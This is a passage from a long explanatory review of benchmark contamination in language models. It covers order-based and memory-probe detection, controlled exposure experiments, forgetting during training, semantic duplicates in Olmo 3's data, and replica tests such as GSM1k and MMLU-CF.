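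A model can have a low rate even if its training data contained test questions. Llama 2 13B reproduced none of the hidden MMLU options, although Meta's search had found about 11% of MMLU in Llama 2's training data. A model can fail this test because it doesn't understand the task. When Deng and colleagues tried several other open models, most gave the correct answer to the question instead of the hidden option, however the researchers phrased the instructions.

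### Testing for the published order

In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) developed a test with a known limit on false alarms. A benchmark file lists its questions in a particular, usually arbitrary, order. A model that never trained on the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than other orders, but a model that did may have learned which question follows which.

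The researchers join the questions into one long text in their published order and calculate how probable the model finds it. They then shuffle the questions and repeat the calculation many times. If m is the number of shuffles and b is the number that the model finds more probable than the published order, then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

With 99 shuffles, there are 100 orders to compare. If the model wasn't trained on the file, the published order is equally likely to take any rank from first to hundredth, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top five, which gives a p of 0.05 or less. A researcher who reports contamination only at or below that threshold will therefore wrongly report it for a clean model at most 5% of the time. This holds regardless of the model's size or its other training data, provided the published order is arbitrary.

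A faster and more sensitive version cuts the file into pieces, usually 50. Within each piece, it compares the published order with the average of many shuffled orders, then tests whether the published order does better across the pieces.

Oren and colleagues tested how much contamination the method could detect by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times in the text and none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, detection became reliable at about four copies.

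Some of MMLU's 57 files don't seem to be in arbitrary order. A file might, for example, keep near-duplicate questions together, and any model could assign that order a higher probability. The researchers therefore dropped 14 files on which the test flagged GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or BioMedLM, which had trained only on biomedical papers. On the other 43 files combined, p was 0.014 for Llama 2 7B and 0.011 for Mistral 7B. The researchers treat these values as suggestive because dropping files this way breaks the test's guarantee, but the Llama 2 result agrees with Meta's own search.

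The lowest p-value they found in a public model was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on the easier part of ARC. Their results table contains 38 tests, and a standard correction for that many lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0013, so this result barely passes. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) reports using the order test on 14 models and four benchmarks with a threshold of 0.05, and identifies OLMo-7B as contaminated on TruthfulQA. This is very weak evidence, because those 56 tests would produce about three false alarms on average even if every model were clean.

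The order test finds only copies of the file in its published order. It can't detect questions scattered across study sites, the exams the questions came from, paraphrases, or a file that a developer shuffled before training. It also requires the probabilities a model assigns to a long text, which companies often don't provide for closed models.

### An audit of MMLU in March 2026

Reddy M and Karmakar used several methods to test GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B for contamination. They drew nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 513 in all. A web search flagged 13.8% of the questions as contaminated, and memory probes flagged 72.5%. They concluded that a substantial part of the models' performance on MMLU comes from memorised content.

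For the web search, they entered the first 150 characters of each question and collected the text snippets from the top five results. They flagged a question if the snippets contained the text of the correct answer and at least 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. A flag is good evidence that the question is online, but not that any of the developers had collected the page, which may not have existed when the developers gathered their data. The search can also miss pages that the developers did collect.

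The 13.8% figure is based on 513 questions and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, but the figures for single subjects are far less precise. The highest, 66.7% for philosophy, is based on six out of nine questions and has a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 93%. The researchers emphasize the ranking of four broad groups of subjects, from science and mathematics at 18.1% to the humanities at 10.3%. That 7.8-point difference has a standard error of about four points, so it could easily be due to chance.

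The 72.5% is the share of questions flagged for each model, averaged over the six models. It combines the hidden-option test, in which a model succeeds if its answer overlaps with at least half of the option's text, and a second task, in which the model has to restore the longest important word of the question. Five of the models restored the word for 50% to 62% of the questions.

Reddy M and Karmakar compare that rate with 0.002%, the chance of picking the right word at random from the whole vocabulary. But language models learn to predict words from context. In the question about threats to the United States, the missing word would be "nonstate", and a model trained on text about security policy could probably predict it even if MMLU wasn't in its training data.

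Half of a hidden option can also be easy to guess, because the visible options often share its wording. If one option is "The first pharyngeal arch", another may well be "The second pharyngeal arch". Deng and colleagues removed items with very similar options for this reason, but the 2026 audit used all 513 questions. The five models reproduced only 13% to 21% of the options exactly.

If both tasks detected memory of the same test items, they should mostly flag the same questions. For GPT-4o, the hidden-option task flagged 37.6% of questions, the missing-word task flagged 62.1%, and at least one of the two flagged 72.9%. Complete overlap would have given a combined figure of 62.1%, and two unrelated tasks would have given about 76%. The actual figure is much closer to 76%, which suggests that the tasks mostly detect different things. The combined figure also includes lucky guesses from both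 tasks.

The audit's estimate of how much contamination raised the scores comes from a formula:

gain = accuracy × share of questions flagged × 0.4

With an accuracy of 74% and 13.8% of questions flagged, the gain is 0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4, or about four points. The factor of 0.4 amounts to assuming that contamination produced 40% of the correct answers on flagged questions. The calculation doesn't compare accuracy on flagged and unflagged questions, which could have tested that assumption. Llama 2's results on MMLU imply a factor of about 0.13, even if contamination caused the whole difference between matched and unmatched items, and that would make the gain 1.4 points. The right factor for these six models could be higher or lower, so we can't tell from the audit how much contamination raised their scores.

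The audit also had GPT-4o reword 100 other MMLU questions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when the new versions described the main people or things indirectly instead of naming them. Some of that drop probably has nothing to do with memory, because a model must first work out what an indirect description refers to. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by subject, which should cover the same answers, gives an average of 66.0% for the original questions instead of 61.5%.

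### DeepSeek-R1's score of 29%

DeepSeek-R1 answered 29.2% of the original versions of those 100 questions correctly, which is within one standard error of the 25% expected from random guessing. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model with R1, got 67.7%.

R1's results on the memory probes were also odd. In 513 attempts at each task, it never reproduced a hidden option exactly or restored a missing word, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches for the options, at 76.6%. Reddy M and Karmakar call this "distributed memorization", meaning that R1 had stored the ideas from MMLU's questions without the exact wording. They think this also made it perform badly on the test itself.

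A more likely explanation is that the scoring program misread R1's answers. R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, and a program that looks for one letter may pick up the wrong one or find none. If it finds none and chooses at random, as Wang and colleagues' program for MMLU-Pro does, the score ends up near chance. The same fault would explain the probe results. Several paragraphs of reasoning never exactly match a single word or a short option, but they are likely to contain many of the option's words, so a program that counted those words would give a high partial score.

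Anyone who holds the memorisation theory would have to explain why R1 never filled a gap that GPT-4o mini filled half the time. Reading R1's raw outputs could settle the question. Until someone does, the 29% shouldn't count as evidence about what R1 knows. Leaving R1 out barely changes the audit's headline figure, since the other five models average 71.7%.

### When a search finds nothing

Estimates of how common contamination is can vary widely with the detection method. *PaCoST* (2024) tests whether a model is more confident about original benchmark questions than about reworded versions. It reported suspected contamination in almost every model it examined and in all six benchmarks, including MMLU, while Oren and colleagues found little sign of widespread contamination with their order test. The order test doesn't detect scattered copies or paraphrases, so it may have missed real contamination.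 The confidence test could give a false positive if a model is less confident about a reworded question because the rewording is clumsy.

The translation experiment shows that these tests can miss contamination. Abbas and colleagues knew that their models had trained on MMLU's questions in Arabic, but a version of the hidden-option test gave a weak or inconsistent signal for most of the models. A second test, which looks for unusually confident predictions of the words in a question, did no better than chance on MMLU for any of the four models. An outside auditor using these tests could have concluded that Mistral 7B had not seen the questions, even though the exposure had raised its score by 11 points.

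*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), an essay arguing that artificial general intelligence is impossible, cites a review of 55 studies, which found no method of detecting contamination to be consistently reliable. The essay concludes that contamination can rarely be ruled out and that high scores are therefore weaker evidence of ability. That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't show that the scores are far too high. Meta found more than 1,500 MMLU items almost word for word in Llama 2's training data, and their presence there raised its score by at most about a point if they were no harder than the rest.

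The strongest detection results, such as a long verbatim match in the training data or a very low p-value from the order test, make it very likely that a model was trained on test material. Landgrebe and Smith also mention an audit by OpenAI in which several companies' models reproduced some of the reference solutions to a programming benchmark. A long solution is much harder to guess than a missing word. But even proof that a model was trained on test material doesn't show what it would have scored otherwise. To estimate that, researchers have to train models with and without the test questions, or write a new test that matches the old one.

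## Experiments that expose models to test questions

In an experiment, the researcher decides which test questions a model trains on, and so can find out whether the model does better on those questions because it memorised them or because they were easier. A search of training data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The exposure effect

The exposure effect is a model's accuracy after training on test questions minus the accuracy it would have had without them, on the same items. If a is the accuracy on an item with exposure and b is the accuracy without it, then

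effect = [(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) + … + (aₙ − bₙ)] / n.

Each item is compared only with itself, so its difficulty cancels out.

The effect on the total score also depends on how much of the test was in the training data. If 14% of the items were, and exposure raises the score on those items by 30 points, the total rises by 0.14 × 30, or about 4 points. The March 2026 audit's estimate for MMLU is based on roughly these figures.

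Strong models have less to gain. A model that would get 90% of the exposed items right anyway can gain at most 10 points on them, which adds only 1.4 points to the total. But training on some test questions can also help with the others. If s is the share of items seen, the full change is

change in total = s × effect on seen items + (1 − s) × effect on unseen items.

With the figures above, a gain of just 2 points on the unseen items would lift the total by 5.9 points instead of 4.2.

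Researchers can measure the effect directly by training two models that differ only in whether they see the test questions, but this takes a lot of compute. A design that takes less is to train one model on a random selection of the questions and compare its accuracy on those with its accuracy on the questions left out. Random selection makes the two sets equally hard on average, but this comparison misses any gain that spreads to the unseen questions. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) combines the two designs. It describes five pairs of training runs on the same background text, where one run in each pair also includes some SQuAD questions. The effect is measured as the accuracy gap between exposed and held-out questions in the contaminated model, minus the same gap in the clean model from that pair.

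### Copies of a test in pretraining

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained separate models from scratch with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set in their training data. The set has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. The models were tiny by current standards, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, and trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter.

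Including up to ten copies of the test questions in the training data barely changed the share of problems solved, but scores jumped to near the maximum at around 100 copies. A hundred copies come to 140 million tokens, or about 2% of the largest model's training data, so contamination on this scale is unlikely to be accidental.

A single copy did let almost all the models predict the reference solutions better than the researchers estimate they could after any amount of clean training. The researchers made that estimate by extrapolating a curve fitted to five small models, so it may not hold for larger ones.

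Long memorised answers are harder for a model to reproduce than short ones. Language models usually choose each token with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature 0, a model always chooses the most probable token. Raising the temperature to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. If a model had a 99% chance of staying on the memorised text at each token, it would have less than a 2% chance of completing a 400-token solution. An MMLU answer is one letter, so a model that has memorised it is very unlikely to get it wrong.

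Experiments on multiple choice did find effects at much lower doses. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, mixed questions from seven tests, of which MMLU supplied about a fifth. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training data and inserted other randomly chosen groups between 4 and 144 times. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the models scored as follows:

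| Model size | Not seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Training on four copies of the test questions raised the 350-million-parameter model's score by 11 points, while ten copies of MATH had almost no effect on Schaeffer's model, which was nearly the same size. Twelve copies raised the largest model's score by the 30 points used in the illustration above. In the researchers' preliminary trials, a single copy often added only a point or two, which was too little to measure reliably.

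In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and randomly assigned each test item to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy was enough to raise accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA and PopQA, which consists of short factual questions without answer options. Accuracy on the items left out did not improve, apart from small gains on PopQA and some versions of HellaSwag.

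The PopQA result raises the question of what contamination means for a test of facts. A model that has learned a fact from a leaked question knows that fact, at least in one wording, so it is wrong to count this as ignorance. But the test-maker chose the question to represent thousands of others that did not leak, and the model's answer no longer indicates whether it knows the answers to those.

### How quickly the effect fades

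In 2022, DeepMind researchers worked out how to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and training text, and trained their Chinchilla model on 20 tokens per parameter. Most companies train their models on far more text than that ratio suggests, and Llama 3 70B trained on more than ten times as much. Bordt and colleagues argue that a model forgets light contamination during such long training runs, and their experiments are the main evidence for that view.

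When researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model on twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, 12 copies of a test question in the training data raised accuracy by 18 points. At 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, 12 copies had no measurable effect. In another run, they inserted all the test questions between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. After a further 12.5 billion tokens of fresh text, the model had no advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times.

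The researchers repeated the experiment with OLMo-7B, a larger open model, by adding four copies of each of four tests partway through its training. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. The model was no longer significantly better than before the contamination on two of the tests, and it kept a gain of about two points on the other two, HellaSwag and PIQA.

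Part of the mechanism is a routine training step called weight decay, which shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every update. If γ is the size of the training steps and λ is the strength of the decay, each update multiplies the contribution of earlier training by 1 − γλ. After T further updates, the share of a contribution that survives is about

(1 − γλ)ᵀ.

With typical-looking values of γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% remains after 100,000 updates. Bordt and colleagues found that the small model forgot faster than this. They applied the calculation to published settings and concluded that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. For Llama 3, the calculation alone is therefore little help in judging whether test questions in the other 90% were forgotten.

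How much a model retains depends heavily on when it sees the test items. In some of Wei and colleagues' runs, the items appeared only during the first quarter of training, and the finished model had not retained them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model retained more than when they were spread throughout. Models are therefore especially likely to retain test questions that appear in material used after pretraining. Forgetting also depends on training with new text. When Bordt and colleagues kept reusing the same 100 million tokens, the effect of contamination levelled off instead of disappearing.

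In these experiments, questions spread evenly through training also had a stronger effect than questions bunched at the end. A popular exam question that appears on many study sites would be spread out in this way. The results make it plausible that one stray copy of MMLU early in a long run does little to the score, but they give less reason to dismiss the effect of questions that appear repeatedly.

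Schaeffer and colleagues found the same dilution on MATH when they trained models for up to 16 times longer on new text. They also fine-tuned the models by training them further on MATH's small, separate set of practice problems. Fine-tuning improved predictions of the test solutions in models that had trained on fewer than ten copies of the test, but worsened them in models that had trained on more copies, because learning the practice problems overwrote some of what those models had memorised.

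### Gains that survive rewording

If exposure taught a model only the exact wording of a test, researchers could remove the effect by rewording the questions. Rewording did remove it in Schaeffer's experiment, where the contaminated models solved almost none of the reworded problems, even with 316 copies of the originals in the training data. However, the clean models could not solve the problems either, so the contaminated models lacked the mathematical ability to recognise a familiar problem in new words.

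In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) tested the effect of rewording with 2,048 invented tasks. Each task presents a short piece of database or Python code with one value missing, such as a threshold that could be 3, 5, 7 or 9. A private list links the task's code name to the value that counts as correct. Nothing in the task reveals that value, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess.

Singh split the tasks in half. For each of two models and each kind of code, Singh trained two adapters (small add-ons to a model's parameters), one on the answers to the first half and the other on the answers to the second. For every task, one version of the model had therefore been trained on the answer and an otherwise similar version had not. This comparison is very close to the definition of the exposure effect.

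Models that had not seen the test questions scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. Exposure to the questions raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by 3.2 points on database tasks and 7.2 points on Python tasks. It raised the larger Gemma 4 31B's accuracy by 10.7 points on database tasks and 4.3 points on Python tasks. The gains were 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh renamed the fields and tables in the code.

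It isn't surprising that these gains survived, because the code name and the four values stayed the same. A student who has memorised that the answer to question 17 is 9 can ignore how the question is phrased. Even the best result, 35.7%, corresponds to only about 14% of answers learned after allowing for guessing, although each answer appeared 64 times in training. The sizes of the gains are specific to this experiment, in which Singh scaled down the adapters' influence. A different setting could have given a different effect.

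Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, ran a similar comparison on real questions. They fine-tuned four open models on the published wording of 100 GSM8K items, repeating the experiment with four random starting points. Compared with control items, accuracy rose by 25 points on the published wording and by 19 points on unseen paraphrases, which changed the names and sentences but kept the numbers and the answer. About three quarters of the gain therefore carried over to the paraphrases, though with a wide interval of 50% to 113%.

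Comparing scores on original and reworded questions would have shown a difference of only 6 points and missed the other 19. Opoku and Banahene made this kind of comparison on five open models and found no clear advantage for the published wording of GSM8K or ARC. They say this result puts a limit on how much the models could have gained from exact wording but is much weaker evidence about contamination as a whole.

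*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) has the same limitation. Xiao and Cheng analysed 74 versions of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned under known conditions. Training on the test set raised accuracy on the original wording by 18.7 points relative to paraphrases, while training on the legitimate practice set did not raise it. They then ranked 47 public models by their scores on the original questions and by their scores on paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

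If most of the gain from a leak also appears on paraphrases, the two rankings would look similar even if some models had gained much more than others. A second comparison, with newly generated questions, provides stronger evidence, and the correlation there was still 0.972. These results make it unlikely that leaks greatly rearranged that group of models. But a single heavily contaminated model can still rise many places. One of the fine-tuned versions fell 17 places on GSM8K when Xiao and Cheng scored it on paraphrases.

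### A search for semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, count a training text as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the problem in the text is enough to solve the item. They call training on these texts soft contamination. For example, one test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does the same job with different code and names.

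The researchers searched the data behind Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They took a random 1% of its pretraining text and all of its later training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. A separate model turned every passage and every test item into a vector, which is a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of two vectors u and v is

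cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. High similarity may mean only that two texts share a topic, so Google's Gemini 3 Flash then judged up to 100 close matches per item in each of five datasets. A stronger Gemini model rechecked the pairs it had flagged.

Every item in MBPP, a test of simple Python programming, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in a test drawn from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. The search found no duplicates for MuSR, a reasoning test built on stories such as murder mysteries. It also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test made up of logic puzzles, in one of Olmo 3's later training sets. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

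Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the pretraining text and Gemini missed some duplicates that human annotators found. However, false alarms would inflate the figures. With 500 candidates per problem, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% would flag over three quarters of the problems even if none had a real duplicate. The second check was meant to prevent this, but the CodeForces figure depends heavily on how well it worked. The MBPP figure is more reliable because about 40% of the close matches were duplicates.

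Standard decontamination removed very few of these texts. The most effective single filter, OpenAI's check for shared 50-character strings, used for GPT-4, caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of those for MBPP. The 13-word rule from GPT-3 caught 6.1% and 0.1%, and all the methods together caught 10.9% and 0.6%. A developer can therefore apply the usual filters in good faith and still train on most of a test's content.

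### Training on the duplicates

To find out whether semantic duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three tests in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, the "seen" half, and then tested it on both halves. The table shows the type of semantic duplicate that led to the highest score on the seen half.

| Test | Before | Exact copies: seen / unseen half | Semantic duplicates: seen / unseen half |
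|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 87.5% / 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on questions it had not trained on as on those it had, which ordinary memorisation can't explain. Training on texts that were merely similar to MuSR items barely helped. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates had almost no effect, except that one heavily altered kind lowered accuracy by more than eight points.

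The researchers call a gain shallow if it extends to the rest of the same test but not to related tests. After training on MuSR duplicates, Olmo 3 did no better on another set of detective puzzles, TrueDetective. But it scored only 28% there, against about 24% for random guessing, so the puzzles may have been too hard to reveal an improvement. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC, which covers school science rather than logic. MBPP had a suitable control in HumanEval, a related programming test, and accuracy on HumanEval rose from 55% to 67%. So the evidence that the gains are shallow is much weaker than the evidence that they are real.

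Those experiments used high concentrations of duplicates. To test a more realistic concentration, the researchers estimated how often duplicates occur naturally. Among the 0.1% of texts closest to a given MBPP item, about 40% were duplicates of it, or about 4 in every 10,000 texts overall. To match that rate, they fine-tuned three models on either 10,000 ordinary examples or the same examples with 500 replaced by MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 questions.

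On the unseen half of MuSR, the contaminated version finished 11.4 points ahead of the clean one for Olmo 3, 9.9 points for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 points for Qwen3.5-9B. The Olmo 3 result is the least convincing, because its two versions were level halfway through and part of the final gap came from the clean version falling from 57.4% to 51.0%.

The rate is natural for simple programming exercises, which are very common in training data, but the researchers applied it to a test that had no duplicates there. Because they duplicated 125 questions at once, 5% of the training examples were MuSR problems, while the clean version was trained on none. Some of the ten-point gain may therefore come from learning how to handle this type of problem, which would help with any item in the test.

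It is unclear whether soft contamination inflates scores on factual tests. Programming and reasoning problems share methods, so solving one can help with the next, but learning that Canberra is the capital of Australia doesn't help anyone name the capital of Kazakhstan. The definition also fits facts badly, because an encyclopedia article that gives the capital of Australia contains everything needed to answer the question, yet models are supposed to acquire knowledge by reading such articles. In Hubble, models trained on paraphrases of MMLU items failed to answer the original questions, whereas models trained on paraphrased biographies could recall the personal details in them. Rewording can evidently help a model learn a fact, but it did not improve MMLU performance in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

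### Practice on the question type

A model can also score higher after training on the type of question a test uses, even if it has seen no item from the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. For example, a developer may add exam-style questions to the pretraining text, or choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark results.

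They compared 56 models that had been through pretraining only, some from before November 2023 and some from after. Around that date, developers began to report adding question-and-answer material to pretraining. To compare models of different sizes fairly, the researchers estimated the amount of computation C behind each one as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and fitted the equation

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

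Here r is the score from guessing, c is the point at which models start to beat that score, and α is how fast accuracy then rises. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older ones that used the same computation. On MMLU, θ was 7.3 points.

The researchers then trained every model for three passes on the same roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. The older models improved a lot, some from chance level, while the newer ones gained little. The newer models' lead on MMLU shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant.

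The extra practice also changed how families of models compared. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models scored higher on MMLU than Llama 2 models built with similar computation, and the older Pythia models did no better than chance, which could be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same trend.

Another experiment makes it unlikely that leaked questions explain the newer models' lead. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer and older models did equally well when the scorer compared the probabilities of complete answers without listing the options. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same items in MMLU's format, with lettered options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. On MMLU itself, the lead nearly vanished when they removed the lettered format. If the newer models had memorised the answers, this should have helped them in both formats.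 The researchers conclude that the newer models were better at multiple choice and did not necessarily know more than older models built with the same computation.

"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" does not regard practising a test's format as cheating. Such practice leaves the test questions unseen and may teach a model to express knowledge it already has, whereas training on leaked questions spoils the test because the model has already seen them. The paper compares format practice to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers of later Games did not ban altitude training, and athletes everywhere took it up.

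Since nobody can stop developers from preparing their models for a test, the remedy is to give every model the same preparation first. After this adjustment, computation explained about 99% of the variation in MMLU scores across the 56 models. This counts in the benchmark's favour, because if it measured only familiarity with its format, scores would have differed little once every model was familiar with it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version of the adjustment that needs no separate practice questions and also brings the rankings on two mathematics tests closer together.

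The adjusted score estimates how well a model could do if all models had the same preparation, whereas the published score measures the model as its developer released it, which is the version a buyer gets. The adjustment requires access to the model's parameters or a way to fine-tune it, so outsiders can't apply it to every leading commercial model.

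## New tests built to match old ones

A replica test is a set of new questions written to match an existing benchmark in content and difficulty. If its makers keep the questions private, no model can have memorised the answers, so a model that relied on memory for the original benchmark should score lower on the replica. Giving a model the new test requires no access to its parameters or training data.

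A drop can also have other causes. The new questions may be harder, or the makers may have selected them differently. Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that leading models got wrong, so a replica without that filter would be easier for reasons that have nothing to do with memory. For any one model,

old score − new score = d + c + chance,

where d is the effect of differences in difficulty and selection, and c is what the model gained from exposure to the old test. One model's two scores can't separate d from c. Comparing several models helps, because a harder test should lower the scores of all similarly strong models, whereas c depends on what each developer trained on.

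### A replica of GSM8K

GSM1k is a replica of GSM8K, the set of school word problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Scale AI had people write it without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each, and the solver must find the selling price that would earn $24. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team dropped any problem where the two answers differed. That check and a final review cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. The team removed another 170 so that the answers would be similar in size to GSM8K's, because large numbers are harder for models.

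The researchers checked in three ways whether GSM1k was as difficult as GSM8K. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two old models trained on text from before GSM8K existed, each did about equally well on both tests.

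These checks can't rule out a small difference in difficulty. With 14 people, the gap of 0.3 problems has a standard error of about 0.4. The two old models are poor at arithmetic, so their scores couldn't have fallen much even on a harder test. The newer models provide better evidence. Several of them, especially the Claude models, scored slightly higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K, which would be odd if GSM1k were harder.

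The team tested models between April and July 2024. The worst drops were about 8 points. At 80% accuracy, the difference between two tests of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance can't explain a drop of 8, though it could explain many of the smaller ones. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral dropped at almost every size. The leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed little or no drop. (A larger figure is also in circulation. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, cite the experiment for a drop of up to 13%, but Zhang and colleagues' paper gives 8%.)

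The leading models may have avoided a drop because their developers cleaned the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone. Even the models whose scores dropped could do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many problems as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

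Leaked questions explain only part of the drops. To estimate whether a model had seen GSM8K, the researchers measured the probability it assigned to the text of the test. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest drops, assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability and barely dropped, although their makers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had trained on similar problems, or had tried several versions of a model and kept the one with the best GSM8K score. Either practice would raise c even if no questions had leaked.

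### A new version of MMLU

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft Research applied a similar idea to knowledge questions in *MMLU-CF*, where CF stands for "contamination-free". They extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from web pages and narrowed them down to 20,000, half of which they keep secret. They reworded the questions and shuffled the options. In about half of the questions, they replaced one randomly chosen option with "None of the other choices".

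They did not try to match MMLU's difficulty. GPT-4o rated the difficulty of questions from 0 to 9, and nearly a third of MMLU fell below 4. Zhao and colleagues wanted a test that would challenge newer models, so they centred theirs on 6. The eight highest-scoring models for which the paper lists ordinary five-example MMLU scores did as follows:

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-CF | Drop | Rank on MMLU | Rank on MMLU-CF |
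|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 73.4% | 14.6 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 70.4% | 16.1 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.3% | 68.8% | 17.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.3% | 71.6% | 13.7 | 4 | 2 |
| Phi-4 | 84.8% | 67.8% | 17.0 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.3% | 63.7% | 18.6 | 6 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.0% | 68.9% | 13.1 | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.8% | 65.5% | 16.3 | 8 | 7 |

Zhao and colleagues present GPT-4o's fall from 88.0% to 73.4% as a sign that their test is both harder and free of contamination. A harder test alone could produce the same fall. Their own breakdown shows how little of it came from changing the wording and order:

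| Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0% | 71.4% | 68.1% |
| New questions, unaltered | 79.8% | 65.3% | 63.8% |
| Reworded | 78.6% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| Reworded and shuffled | 77.9% | 62.8% | 61.8% |
| With "None of the other choices" added | 73.4% | 58.2% | 57.1% |

Rewording and shuffling together lowered each model's score by between 1.9 and 2.5 points. Adding "None of the other choices" lowered scores by about 4.6 points, but this makes the task harder even for a model that has never seen the question, because in roughly one question in eight it has to reject three wrong options without seeing the right answer. The remaining loss, 8.2 points for GPT-4o, appeared before the researchers altered anything. The experiment can't show how much of that loss came from harder questions, a different mix of subjects or the absence of whatever advantage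 GPT-4o had gained from seeing MMLU.

Differences between the models are more informative. The eight models' drops range from 13.1 to 18.6 points, but they would be about the same if the new test were harder for every model by the same amount. Llama 3.3 70B led the older Llama 3 70B by 4.3 points on MMLU but had no lead on MMLU-CF. Exposure to MMLU or practice with it could explain that. So could different test settings, since the paper's MMLU column mixes several.

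Zhao and colleagues took MMLU-CF's questions from public web pages, so the models may also have trained on the originals. MMLU-CF is a new selection of existing questions, whereas people wrote GSM1k from scratch. Both experiments tested models that companies have since replaced.

### Scores and rankings

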